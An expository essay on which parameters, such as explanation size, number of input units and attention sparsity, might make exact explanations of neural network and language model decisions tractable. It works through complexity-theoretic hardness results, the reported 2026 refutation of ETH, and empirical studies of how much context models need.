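# Which structural parameters of frontier AI models could stay small enough for tractable explanation

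## What makes explanation hard, and how a small parameter can help

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which are set during training, and a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its day) has many billions of them. Anyone with the weights can recompute an output exactly, but this does not give a short explanation of which parts of the input determined the output and which parts would have had to differ for the output to change. The field of explainable AI looks for such explanations. Most of its commonly used tools produce estimates, such as a score for how much each word contributed. A smaller body of work, formal explainability, seeks explanations that hold without exception, as a theorem does. These are the explanations that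 could support an argument that a system is safe.

For most kinds of model, no known method finds exact explanations in reasonable time on every input, and there are good theoretical reasons to think that no such method exists. But a problem that is hard in general can become easy when some measurable quantity is small. Complexity theorists call such a quantity a parameter, and they study how running time depends on it separately from the length of the input. (This is unrelated to the machine-learning use of "parameter" for a network's weights.) For a neural network, the candidates include the size of the explanation, the number of input units, the width of the network and the number of internal features active at once.

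### One decision explained by hand

Suppose a mail filter checks three yes-or-no facts about a message: whether the sender is on a blocklist (s), whether the message contains a link (l), and whether it asks for a password (p). The filter blocks the message if s holds or if l and p both hold, which in symbols is s ∨ (l ∧ p). Each fact is an input unit, meaning an element of the input that an explanation can refer to. For a large model, the units might be pixels, words or whole documents. The filter lets through three of the eight possible messages: the one with no warning signs, the one with only a link, and the one that only asks for a password.

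Now a message arrives for which all three facts hold, and the filter blocks it. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) analysed explanations for decision trees, rule lists and similar models. Its two central definitions lead to different explanations of why the filter blocked the message.

A sufficient explanation, also called abductive, is a set of input units whose actual values guarantee the decision whatever values the other units take. The set {s} is sufficient because all three messages that get through come from senders who are not on the blocklist. The set {l, p} is also sufficient because no message that gets through has both a link and a password request. But {l} alone is not sufficient, because a message with only a link gets through.

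A contrastive explanation is a set of units that someone could change to alter the decision. Removing the sender from the blocklist and deleting the link leaves a message that only asks for a password. That message passes, so {s, l} is contrastive, and so is {s, p} by the same reasoning. Changing a single unit is not enough, because a blocklisted sender stops the message on its own, and the link and password request together also stop it.

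A set of units is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one unit with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, changing the units in that contrastive explanation could flip the decision while the set stayed fixed, so the set would not force the decision. Conversely, if a set does not force the decision, some other input agrees with the original on that set but gets a different result, and the units on which the two inputs differ form a contrastive explanation that shares no unit with the set. Looking for a small sufficient explanation is therefore a case of the Hitting Set problem, where we are given a collection of sets and must choose a few elements so that every set contains at least one of them. The search is harder here because the collection of contrastive explanations is not given in advance.

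Both {s} and {l, p} are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any unit makes them insufficient, but only {s} is smallest. A subset-minimal explanation can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one. If we replaced the pair of conditions with a thousand conditions that must all hold together, the same message would have one subset-minimal explanation with a thousand units and another with a single unit. A reader could use the short explanation but would get little from the long one, even though neither contains anything redundant.

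The two standards also differ in how much computation they require. To find a subset-minimal explanation, start with all the units, which are sufficient together, and go through them one at a time, discarding each unit whose removal leaves a sufficient set. This takes n checks for n units. The result depends on the order, since trying to discard s first leaves {l, p}, while trying l first leaves {s}. No comparable one-pass procedure finds a smallest explanation, because an early discard can rule out the smallest set even if the remaining units are sufficient. For this reason, Ordyniak and colleagues treat finding a subset-minimal explanation and finding a smallest one as separate computational problems. They also define global explanations, in which a partial list of values forces the same decision on every input that matches it. For example, "sender on the blocklist" is a global explanation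 for blocking.

### Why checking and finding differ

Three yes-or-no units have eight possible inputs, and a person can inspect them all. With n units there are 2^n inputs, and the question becomes whether some method avoids going through every one.

Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an everyday version of the problem in his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Suppose a manager at Meta wants to find a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since it requires looking up only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group of 300.

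An algorithm is fast here if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class in which every yes answer has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, such as the list of 300 names for the clique. coNP is the class in which every no answer has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and coNP-hard if the same holds for coNP. Most researchers, including Fortnow, believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open as of December 2026.

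Explanation questions fall naturally into these classes. "Can someone flip this decision by changing at most k units?" is in NP, because the altered input proves a yes. "Is this set of units sufficient?" is in coNP, because one counterexample proves a no, while a yes is a claim about every possible completion of the set. "Is there a sufficient explanation with at most k units?" combines both difficulties, because someone has to find a set and then prove a claim about all its completions. Complexity theorists generally place such problems one level above both NP and coNP.

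To prove that explaining a model's decisions is hard, one takes a problem already known to be hard, builds a model from it, and shows that any explanation of the model's decision would reveal the solution. Ordyniak and colleagues identify two properties that make such proofs possible for a class of models. The first is that, given a list of sets of features, one can quickly build a model that accepts an input exactly when its active features match one of the sets. The second is the same, except that the active features only have to contain one of the sets. Either property is enough to encode Clique or Hitting Set in a question about explanation. Neural networks with one hidden layer have both, because each set can have its own hidden unit that fires on a match, and the output can fire if any hidden unit does. Another kind of proof uses constant models, which give every input the same decision.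 A model is constant exactly when the empty set is a sufficient explanation, so if recognising a constant model is hard, explanation is hard as well.

Such proofs concern the worst case. They show that every fast general method fails on some networks, often contrived ones, but not that it would fail on a network trained on ordinary data. Fortnow similarly points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. A small parameter is one way to specify what might separate those instances from the contrived ones.

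### Measuring time in two quantities

Let n be the length of the input and k the parameter. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant and f is any computable function. The running time can grow very quickly with k, but it grows only as a fixed power of n.

The Vertex Cover problem shows how such an algorithm can arise. The task is to choose k nodes of a graph so that every connection touches at least one of them. The algorithm picks any connection that no chosen node touches yet. One of that connection's two endpoints must be in the answer, so the algorithm tries both and repeats. Each choice uses one of the k places, so the process branches at most k times in a row and has at most 2^k outcomes. The work for each outcome is a modest power of n.

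XP is the larger class of problems solvable in time n^f(k). For any fixed k, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent rises with k. Clique is in XP because it can be solved by checking every group of k nodes.

With n = 100,000 input units and k = 10, 2^k · n is about 10^8 steps, which take a tenth of a second on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. There are about 3 × 10^43 ten-element subsets of those units, and listing them at one per step would take the same machine more than 10^26 years. Doubling the number of units doubles the first time and multiplies the second by about a thousand.

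An FPT algorithm can still be useless if f grows too fast. For example, if f(k) = 2^(2^k), then f(10) is already about 10^308. An XP algorithm can be practical for very small k, since 100,000 units have only about 5 × 10^9 pairs. But finding sufficient explanations requires checking each subset as well as listing it, and for neural networks that check is in general coNP-hard by itself.

The standard evidence that a problem is not FPT is W[1]-hardness. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique parameterized by the clique size k, under translations that keep the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one. Despite decades of work, nobody has found an FPT algorithm for Clique. Hitting Set belongs to W[2], the level above W[1], and there are further levels above that. W[1]-hard problems may still be in XP, so a small k can still help.

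The worst outcome is hardness at constant parameter, where the problem remains NP-hard or coNP-hard even when k is fixed at some small number. In map colouring, the textbook case, it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph's nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected nodes share a colour. The number of colours is therefore useless as a parameter for making the problem tractable.

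### Three tests for a candidate quantity

A quantity could make the explanation of frontier models tractable only if it passes three tests.

1. A theorem gives tractability in it. There must be a proof that the explanation problem is FPT in the quantity, or at least in XP with an exponent low enough to use, and the proof must cover the kind of model and the kind of explanation in question.
2. Its value in current models is small. "Small" depends on f. With f(k) = 2^k and 100,000 units, k = 30 means about 30 hours at a billion steps a second, and k = 50 means more than three thousand years.
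3. The value stays small as models grow.

A quantity can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. For example, the number n of yes-or-no input units passes the first test whenever running the model takes little compute, because trying all 2^n inputs is an FPT algorithm with n as the parameter, but it fails the second for any long document. A quantity may also pass the first test only in combination with others, because many tractability theorems require several quantities to be small at once. Complexity theorists handle this by using the sum of those quantities as a single parameter. Ordyniak and colleagues count 2,304 combinations of problem, variant and parameters for their comparatively simple models, and a tractability result for one combination doesn't show that any of its parameters is sufficient alone.

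The third test depends more on how fast k grows than on whether it grows. If k grows only as the base-2 logarithm of n, then 2^k is about n and 2^k · n is about n^2, which is tolerable. If k grows as the square root of n, then 100,000 units give a k of about 316, and 2^k has 96 digits. If k is 10 today and doubles with each generation of models, it reaches 80 after three generations, and 2^k grows by a factor of about 10^21.

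### What the hardness results assume

Failing the first test is not conclusive, because every hardness result in this area is conditional. W[1]-hardness rules out an FPT algorithm only if FPT ≠ W[1], and hardness at a constant parameter value does so only if P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either inequality. Until October 2026, many researchers also relied on a bolder assumption, which turned out to be false.

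The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps. According to Pilipczuk's 2017 summer-school slides, *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, ETH was adopted because it could separate running times that other assumptions seemed too weak to separate. P ≠ NP rules out polynomial time for a hard problem, but did not seem to settle whether 2^(n/log n) or 2^(√n) is achievable, and FPT ≠ W[1] did not seem to distinguish a running time of n^(√k) from one of n^k.

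On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes ETH, and Anthropic followed with its own. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the result. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, the algorithm decides satisfiability, and even counts the satisfying assignments, with an exponent of order n · log log n / √(log n), which is less than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough. A slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH, comes with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. Simpler arguments soon appeared. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an 18-page elementary and self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

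The new algorithms also refute FPT ≠ M[1], a statement closer to parameterized complexity. M[1] is a class between FPT and W[1], built from SAT formulas that are tiny relative to the length of the input. One example is a 3-SAT formula with k · log₂ N variables in an input padded to length N. Trying all assignments takes 2^(k · log₂ N) = N^k steps, a running time typical of XP. An algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below 1/k of the number of variables needs only about N steps once N is large. Smaller cases add a running time that depends only on k, so the problem is in FPT. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to one version of ETH, which the new algorithms also refute.

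The same approach does not work for Clique. Clique can also be written as a formula, with k blocks of log₂ n bits that name the chosen nodes, so it again has about k · log₂ n variables. But the clauses that forbid unconnected pairs have up to 2 · log₂ n entries each, and the new algorithms need clauses of fixed length. Splitting the long clauses into short ones introduces far too many new variables. Still, according to one of the bounds that Molter collects, an algorithm for SAT with clauses of any length and a similarly subexponential dependence on the number of variables would put Clique in FPT and refute FPT ≠ W[1].

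| Hypothesis | What it excludes | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT in polynomial time | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | a k-clique in time f(k) · n^c | Open |
| FPT ≠ M[1] | 3-SAT with k · log N variables in time f(k) · N^c | Refuted |
| ETH | 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) for every c > 0 | Refuted |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0 | Open |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | one-per-row clique in a k × k grid in time 2^(o(k log k)) | Open |

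### Which results keep their support

The refutation doesn't affect the algorithms, because a proof that an explanation problem is FPT never depended on a hypothesis. Proofs of NP-hardness or coNP-hardness at constant parameter still rest on P ≠ NP, and proofs of W[1]- or W[2]-hardness still rest on FPT ≠ W[1]. Ordyniak and colleagues state their hardness results in these classes, so their classification of easy and hard cases still holds.

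The failure of ETH removes the support for some claims about exactly how fast an algorithm could be. Under ETH, no algorithm could find a clique of size k in time f(k) · n^(o(k)), so the obvious search was essentially the best possible. The strong form of ETH, which also fails, supported similar claims about problems already in P. Computational Complexity cautions that the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. They are open again unless some other argument settles them.

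For explanation, this affects how fast f(k) has to grow. Suppose a problem is FPT with f(k) = 2^k. ETH-based bounds were the usual reason not to hope for 2^(√k). At k = 100, 2^k is about 10^30 and 2^(√k) is 1,024, so a parameter that looks too large for today's algorithms might be small enough for better ones. Gasarch suggested, half in jest, that the refutation could be seen as good news.

*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Gasarch, Computational Complexity, 2026) considers how much confidence the surviving assumptions deserve after such a month. It includes a previously unpublished note from two years earlier, which lists Gasarch's reasons for believing P ≠ NP, ETH and two conjectures about problems in P. The first conjecture is that finding three numbers that sum to zero among n integers takes essentially n^2 steps, and the second is that finding all shortest paths in a network takes essentially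 n^3. For P ≠ NP he could cite the Cook–Levin theorem, by which a fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. For the other three, his only evidence was that many people had failed to do better, and he wished for a theorem like Cook–Levin. All three have since been refuted, the last two by Anthropic algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

By that standard, FPT ≠ W[1] looks closer to P ≠ NP than to ETH, since W[1] is a broad class and Clique is among its hardest problems, so a fast algorithm for Clique would give fast algorithms for the whole class. But ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], and anyone who believed FPT ≠ W[1] because of ETH now needs another reason.

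### Proposed replacements

Molter proposes deriving stronger lower bounds from FPT ≠ W[1] itself. The method reduces a Clique instance with n nodes to an instance of a target problem whose parameter p is at most g(k) · log₂ n, for some function g. If an algorithm solved the target problem in 2^(o(p)) steps, then for large p its exponent would be at most p/g(k), and hence at most log₂ n. The exponential factor would then be at most n, so Clique would be FPT, contradicting the assumption. This argument excludes only algorithms for which one can compute, from k, how large p must be for the bound on the exponent to hold.

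With this method, Molter recovers many published bounds and proves seven new ones, six of which have the same form of exponent as the bounds based on ETH. Several concern treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree and on which many FPT algorithms depend. Molter also notes that earlier reductions rule out any f(k) · r^(o(k)) algorithm for Hitting Set with r elements to choose from, assuming FPT ≠ W[1] and similar computability conditions. So if a hardness proof for an explanation problem encodes Hitting Set and increases k by at most a constant factor, its conclusion that no algorithm is much faster than listing subsets should still hold under FPT ≠ W[1], a weaker assumption than ETH. It seems that more can be proved from FPT ≠ W[1] than the 2017 slides suggested.

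*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, publishing as the MIT Hardness Group) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power. The group proves that the hypothesis is equivalent to "Weak ETH", the same statement for 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables, and gives a rule for converting old results. If a reduction from 3-SAT turns a formula of size s into an instance with parameter k of about s^b, then under the hypothesis the target problem has no algorithm with exponent k^(1/b − ε). For Vertex Cover, ETH excluded 2^(o(k)), while the Satisfiability Hypothesis excludes 2^(k^0.99).

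The drawback is that logarithmic factors are lost. ETH gave some problems a bound of 2^(o(k)) and others a bound of 2^(o(k log k)), but under the Satisfiability Hypothesis both become the same weaker statement. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, a co-author of the explanation study above, proposes to keep the sharper bounds by assuming one of them. In his k × k Clique problem, the nodes form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to find a clique with one node from each row. Trying all k^k selections takes 2^(k log k) steps, and he hypothesizes that no algorithm improves on the order of that exponent. Molter reports that this hypothesis implies that Clique has no f(k) · n^(o(k)) algorithm, and therefore that FPT ≠ W[1]. A faster method for finding k-cliques appeared in November 2026, but Brunner and colleagues point out that on these grids it improves only a constant in the exponent.

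Molter's route is the most attractive for explanation problems because it needs no assumption beyond the one W[1]-hardness already requires. The other two would imply more if true, but researchers have had little time to challenge them seriously in their new role. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis fails, Brunner and colleagues would fall back on the claim that SAT needs time 2^(L^β) for some positive β, which is essentially what Computational Complexity had suggested informally at the start of November.

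### What the new algorithm changes in practice

Formal explanation tools often hand their checks to SAT solvers. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm would not speed up those checks, because it offers no advantage over exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate the input size at which the algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. The version that attains the stated bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10^10) variables. Other authors' variants could have lower thresholds.

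Lower thresholds alone would not make the idea work for neural networks, because the saving applies to the number of variables in the formula, and the standard way of writing a computation as a 3-SAT formula introduces a new variable for every logical gate. A network that performs a trillion multiplications on one input needs at least a trillion variables. At that size the factor log log n / √(log n) is about 0.84 with logarithms to base 2, so even with a hidden constant of 1 the exponent would be more than 800 billion. By comparison, trying every setting of 100,000 yes-or-no input units is already infeasible with an exponent of 100,000.

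## Explanation size

Explanation size, written k, is the obvious parameter to try first because a long explanation is of little use to a person. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) cites the psychologist George Miller for the view that more than nine features are probably too many. If k never needs to exceed nine, we could tolerate an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly with k.

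A small k makes it easier to search for an explanation, because n input units have roughly n^k/k! subsets of size k. The algorithm must also check whether a given subset is an explanation. For sufficient explanations, a small k makes this check harder, if anything, because fixing k of n yes-or-no units leaves 2^(n−k) possible inputs to consider.

### Sufficient explanations are hard even at size zero

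A decision has a sufficient explanation of size 0, the empty set, exactly when the network is constant. An algorithm that quickly checked for such an explanation could therefore recognise constant networks, which is enough to solve 3-SAT.

To see why, take a formula with three clauses:

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

We can turn it into a network with one hidden unit per clause. The units use the common activation function relu(t) = max(0, t), and each one outputs 1 if the input violates its clause and 0 otherwise:

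- h₁ = relu(1 − x − y − z) is 1 only when x, y and z are all 0.
- h₂ = relu(x − y) is 1 only when x = 1 and y = 0.
- h₃ = relu(y − z) is 1 only when y = 1 and z = 0.

The output unit gives 1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs 1 exactly on the satisfying assignments. The hidden units combine logical gates from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020). *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* writes NOT as relu(1 − x) and AND of m inputs as relu(x₁ + … + x_m − (m − 1)).

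On the input (0, 0, 0) the network outputs 0, because h₁ = 1. The empty set is not sufficient for this decision, since (0, 0, 1) satisfies all three clauses and so the network outputs 1 on it. Adding a fourth clause, ¬z, with the hidden unit h₄ = relu(z), makes the formula unsatisfiable. The new clause requires z = 0, the third then requires y = 0, and the second then requires x = 0, which violates the first. The network therefore outputs 0 on every input, and the empty set is sufficient.

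The same method works for any formula. We build the network and run it on one input. If the output is 1, that input satisfies the formula. If the output is 0, the empty set is sufficient for that output exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The explanation problem is thus coNP-hard at k = 0. Unless P = NP, it has neither an FPT nor an XP algorithm in k.

The difficulty doesn't depend on the network being constant. Suppose we add k extra inputs, each with a hidden unit that forces the output to 1 whenever that input is 1. We then explain the output at an input where all k are 0 and the output is 0. Every sufficient explanation must contain all k extra inputs, because switching on any one of them changes the output. Those k inputs are sufficient by themselves exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the problem is hard for non-constant networks at every fixed k. Since only one set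 of size k could be sufficient, the difficulty lies entirely in checking that set, not in searching for it.

Ordyniak and colleagues find the same hardness at constant explanation size for lists of if-then rules and for ensembles of decision trees. For a single decision tree, however, checking whether a set is a sufficient explanation takes polynomial time, so trying all sets of size k gives an XP algorithm, but finding a smallest sufficient explanation is still W[1]-hard.

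### Exact results for neural networks

Barceló and colleagues showed that three explanation questions about multilayer perceptrons are each complete for a complexity class, meaning that the question belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Multilayer perceptrons are networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The study compared them with perceptrons, which have no hidden layer and only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and with a type of decision diagram that generalises decision trees. All inputs are yes-or-no values.

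| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k units? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k units alter the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ, the level above NP and coNP, contains the problems that would be in NP if NP questions could be answered in a single step. A fast SAT solver could therefore check whether a given set is sufficient, but finding a smallest sufficient set may still take a great many calls to the solver.

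Perceptrons are easy to explain because each unit contributes a fixed amount for or against the decision. Sorting the units by that amount and taking the top k is enough to find a set that fixes the decision or one that overturns it. With a hidden layer, the effect of one unit depends on the values of others, so sorting no longer works. The hardness results apply even to networks with a small fixed number of layers, though depth still has a subtler effect.

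Finding a smallest sufficient explanation remains hard under several natural relaxations. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) extends the hardness result to inputs with any discrete or continuous values, and proves that even approximating the smallest size is intractable. The result also covers baseline sufficiency, where the units outside the explanation take fixed reference values instead of all possible values. Checking whether a set of units is sufficient then takes one run of the network, so the hardness comes from the search alone.

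The same paper describes a way to train networks to give smaller explanations. The network learns to output a subset of its input along with its prediction. One added term in the training objective rewards subsets that are sufficient for the prediction, and another penalises large ones. This training could keep k small as models grow. The subsets would still need to be checked, because one may fail on some input that training never covered.

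Tools that guarantee sufficiency work on much smaller systems than frontier models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) computes provably sufficient sets of pixels for classifiers of handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs, with time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by computing bounds on the network's output over whole ranges of inputs. If the bounds show that the decision cannot change, the set is sufficient. If the bounds are too loose, the tool has to keep units it could have dropped, so *FAME* also measures how far its explanation could be from a minimal one. It reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than an earlier tool on medium to large networks.

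### Contrastive explanations are cheap to check

Suppose A is a smallest contrastive explanation, meaning a smallest set of yes-or-no units whose change can alter a decision. An input that alters the decision by changing only units in A must flip all of them, because if one kept its value, the others would form a smaller contrastive explanation. Only one input does this, so we can check a candidate set by flipping all its units and running the model once.

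Ordyniak and colleagues use this to prove that finding a smallest contrastive explanation is in XP for every model that runs in polynomial time. The algorithm flips each set of at most k units and checks whether the decision changes, which takes on the order of n^k model runs. It needs only the model's outputs, so the theorem applies to a frontier language model as well as a decision tree, if each unit has two values.

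Testing every set of k units is feasible only when k is very small. With 1,000 units and a thousand model runs per second, testing all pairs takes about eight minutes, all triples about two days, and all sets of four nearly 16 months. Testing all sets of nine, Miller's limit, would take more than 80 billion years.

For neural networks, no algorithm can avoid the growing exponent in general, assuming FPT ≠ W[1]. Barceló and colleagues prove NP-hardness by encoding Vertex Cover. Their formula has a variable for each node of a graph and a clause (x_u ∨ x_v) for each edge. Starting from the input in which every variable is 0, switching on k variables satisfies the formula exactly when the corresponding k nodes touch every edge. This encoding does not rule out an FPT algorithm, because Vertex Cover has one. However, clauses can contain more than two variables, so the same construction can encode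 Hitting Set, with each clause listing the members of one set. The smallest change to the input is then a smallest hitting set. Because k stays the same, finding a smallest change is W[2]-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. The lower bound for Hitting Set that Molter described also carries over.

Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding a smallest contrastive explanation is also hard for some simpler models. The problem is W[1]-hard for ensembles of decision trees, even if every tree has constant size, and W[2]-hard for rule lists. But for a single decision tree, it can be solved in polynomial time.

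The one-run check also relies on each unit having only one alternative value. If a unit has v possible values, a set of k units has (v − 1)^k combinations in which all of them change, and the algorithm must try each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has about 10^8 single-token replacements and about 5 × 10^15 two-token replacements. A language model stores some weights for every token in its vocabulary, so v is no larger than the model and the problem is still in XP, but the base of the power grows from n to about n · v. Numerical inputs are worse, because a single 64-bit number has more than 10^19 settings and the alternatives to a truly continuous value cannot be listed. Allowing only deletions restores two values per unit, but the explanation then shows which parts of the text mattered by their presence, and not what different text would have changed the answer.

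Asking a model for the smallest change that would alter its prediction is not a reliable substitute for searching for it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease, using datasets with only two to four features. Models gave the smallest valid change in 2.89% of cases on average when asked only for a change that would alter their prediction, and no model exceeded 32% when asked explicitly for a minimal one. OpenAI's o3 always proposed changes that altered its prediction, but on the heart disease data they exceeded the smallest valid change by half the full span of the dataset on average. Later models may do better. Testing whether a proposed change alters the prediction is easy, but showing that no smaller change would work still requires the search.

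### How large explanations are in language models

Exact sufficiency is a very strong requirement for a language model. The tokens outside the set can take any values, including ones that spell out an instruction to answer differently, so a small set of tokens will presumably guarantee an output only rarely. Researchers have mostly used weaker tests, in which they remove the rest of the text and check whether the output stays the same.

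Another option is to restrict the alternatives. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) studies models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. A "retention rule" guarantees that the answer has some property whenever certain documents are present, regardless of which other retrieved documents are included. This is an exact sufficient explanation in which each document is either present or absent. In the paper's example, one of three medical documents is enough to make the model recommend an ineffective treatment for long COVID. Brute force requires one run for every combination of documents, which is feasible for units this coarse.

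In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging numbers for individual tokens. They took sequences from six collections of text, including news articles, government reports and book chapters, and kept those where a model predicted the next token correctly and by a clear margin. They then hid all but the last 32 tokens and revealed earlier ones until the model made the same confident prediction again. In 75–80% of sequences of up to about 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. The three models had 7 or 8 billion weights.

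Under this deletion test, 96 is an upper bound on what most predictions need, since the visible stretch may include irrelevant words. But most next tokens are not decisions anyone would want explained, and many only finish a word or a stock phrase. The sequences that need more context form a long tail, which is heavier in long documents than in short ones. The required context also grew when Vakilian and colleagues tested for a similar probability distribution over next tokens instead of the same top token. Under their strictest criterion, a sizeable group of shorter sequences needed nearly the whole input. And 96 is small only relative to the document's length, since an algorithm with f(k) = 2^k would take about 8 × 10^28 steps at k = 96.

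Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, studied a whole task instead of a single token. They started with a 1,749-character prompt containing worked examples of translating programming requests into logical expressions. An automated procedure removed pieces of the prompt, keeping each cut only if the model still produced the original expressions for two test requests in two separate runs. Across six models and two output randomness settings, it removed 65.3% of the characters on average. Llama-3.3-70B did best, needing only about 220 characters in one run, while Mistral-Small-24B needed more than 1,000.

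Removing any single remaining piece from the shortened prompts would change the result, but these prompts may not be the shortest possible. Under exact sufficiency, adding units to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. This does not hold for deletion tests, because restoring deleted text can make a model fail where it succeeded without that text.

The evidence on model scale is mixed and comes from a single prompt. In the study by Alfageeh and colleagues, an average of 79% and 86% of the prompt could be removed for the two models with 70 billion weights or more, compared with 52% for a model with 8 billion. The regression associates each additional 10 billion weights with 4.3 percentage points more removable text. But the differences between model families were larger than the effect of scale, and less of the prompt could be removed for the model with 24 billion weights than for either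 of the two smaller ones.

*Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) provides a broader comparison and the best evidence on input length. In a language model, attention operations combine information from earlier tokens, giving each token an attention weight. The experiment limited every attention operation to the N tokens with the highest attention weights, and found the smallest N that kept the average prediction loss within 5% of normal. With 1,024 tokens of web text, nine models with 1 to 24 billion weights needed an N of 12 to 226. The required N showed no clear trend with model size. It was 18 and 16 for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and 14 and 32 for Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion.

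Mudarisov and colleagues then varied the amount of context for three of the models, scoring the same 128 final tokens each time. The required N on web text was as follows.

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |

In these runs and a parallel set on Wikipedia text, eight times as much context required an N 4.1 to 6.6 times as large, which is growth of roughly n^0.7 to n^0.9. Each operation needs a smaller share of a longer context, but 2^k depends on the number of tokens, not the share. If the Llama model's trend continued to 100,000 tokens, N would be around 1,500. This is a long extrapolation from four short context lengths, and the experiment does not establish a scaling law.

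N can also understate the size of a sufficient explanation. Each operation picks its own tokens, so all the operations together may use far more than N of them, and a small average loss can hide large changes on individual predictions. N can also grow when the amount of useful information does not. In a further test, the researchers kept the fact needed to answer a question fixed and surrounded it with up to 4,000 tokens of background. The required N rose substantially in several models, though the response was weaker and irregular in one. They explain the rise with a simple probability model. If K tokens out of L are useful, and each of the others has probability p of outranking the weakest useful one, then keeping all the useful tokens requires K + (L − K)p places on average. With p fixed, this number grows linearly with L even if K stays the same. In practice p may fall as the context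 grows, which would slow the growth.

The smallest set of relevant tokens could thus stay small while the number of tokens that attention has to keep grows. Even then, proving that the set is sufficient would remain coNP-hard in general. Contrastive explanations are more promising because they can be small even when sufficient explanations are large. If a decision requires a thousand facts all to hold, its smallest sufficient explanation has a thousand units, but changing any one of them alters the decision. For a language model whose input tokens can be replaced freely, one or two well-chosen replacements may often be enough to change the output, although none of these studies measured how often. The search time would then depend mainly on the number of positions and possible replacements.

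## Number and coarseness of input units

The number of positions and the number of possible replacements both depend on how we divide the input. One prompt can count as 100,000 tokens or as 20 documents. If the number of yes-or-no units, n, is small enough, we can run the model on all 2^n combinations, store the decisions in a table, and derive the explanations from the table without a clever algorithm.

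A set of units is sufficient if the decision stays the same when only those units are present and if the set remains sufficient when any one other unit is added. We can therefore work down from the full set and mark every sufficient set with about n · 2^n lookups and no further model runs. The smallest marked set is the smallest sufficient explanation, and the same table gives the smallest contrastive explanation. This method works for any model we can run.

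A table with one run for every subset of the input units needs about 10^6 runs for 20 paragraphs and about 10^12 for 40. If the units are 100,000 individual tokens, the number of runs has 30,103 digits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens. If each paragraph has 100 tokens and the average run includes half of the paragraphs, the table costs about $10,500 for 20 paragraphs and about $22 billion for 40.

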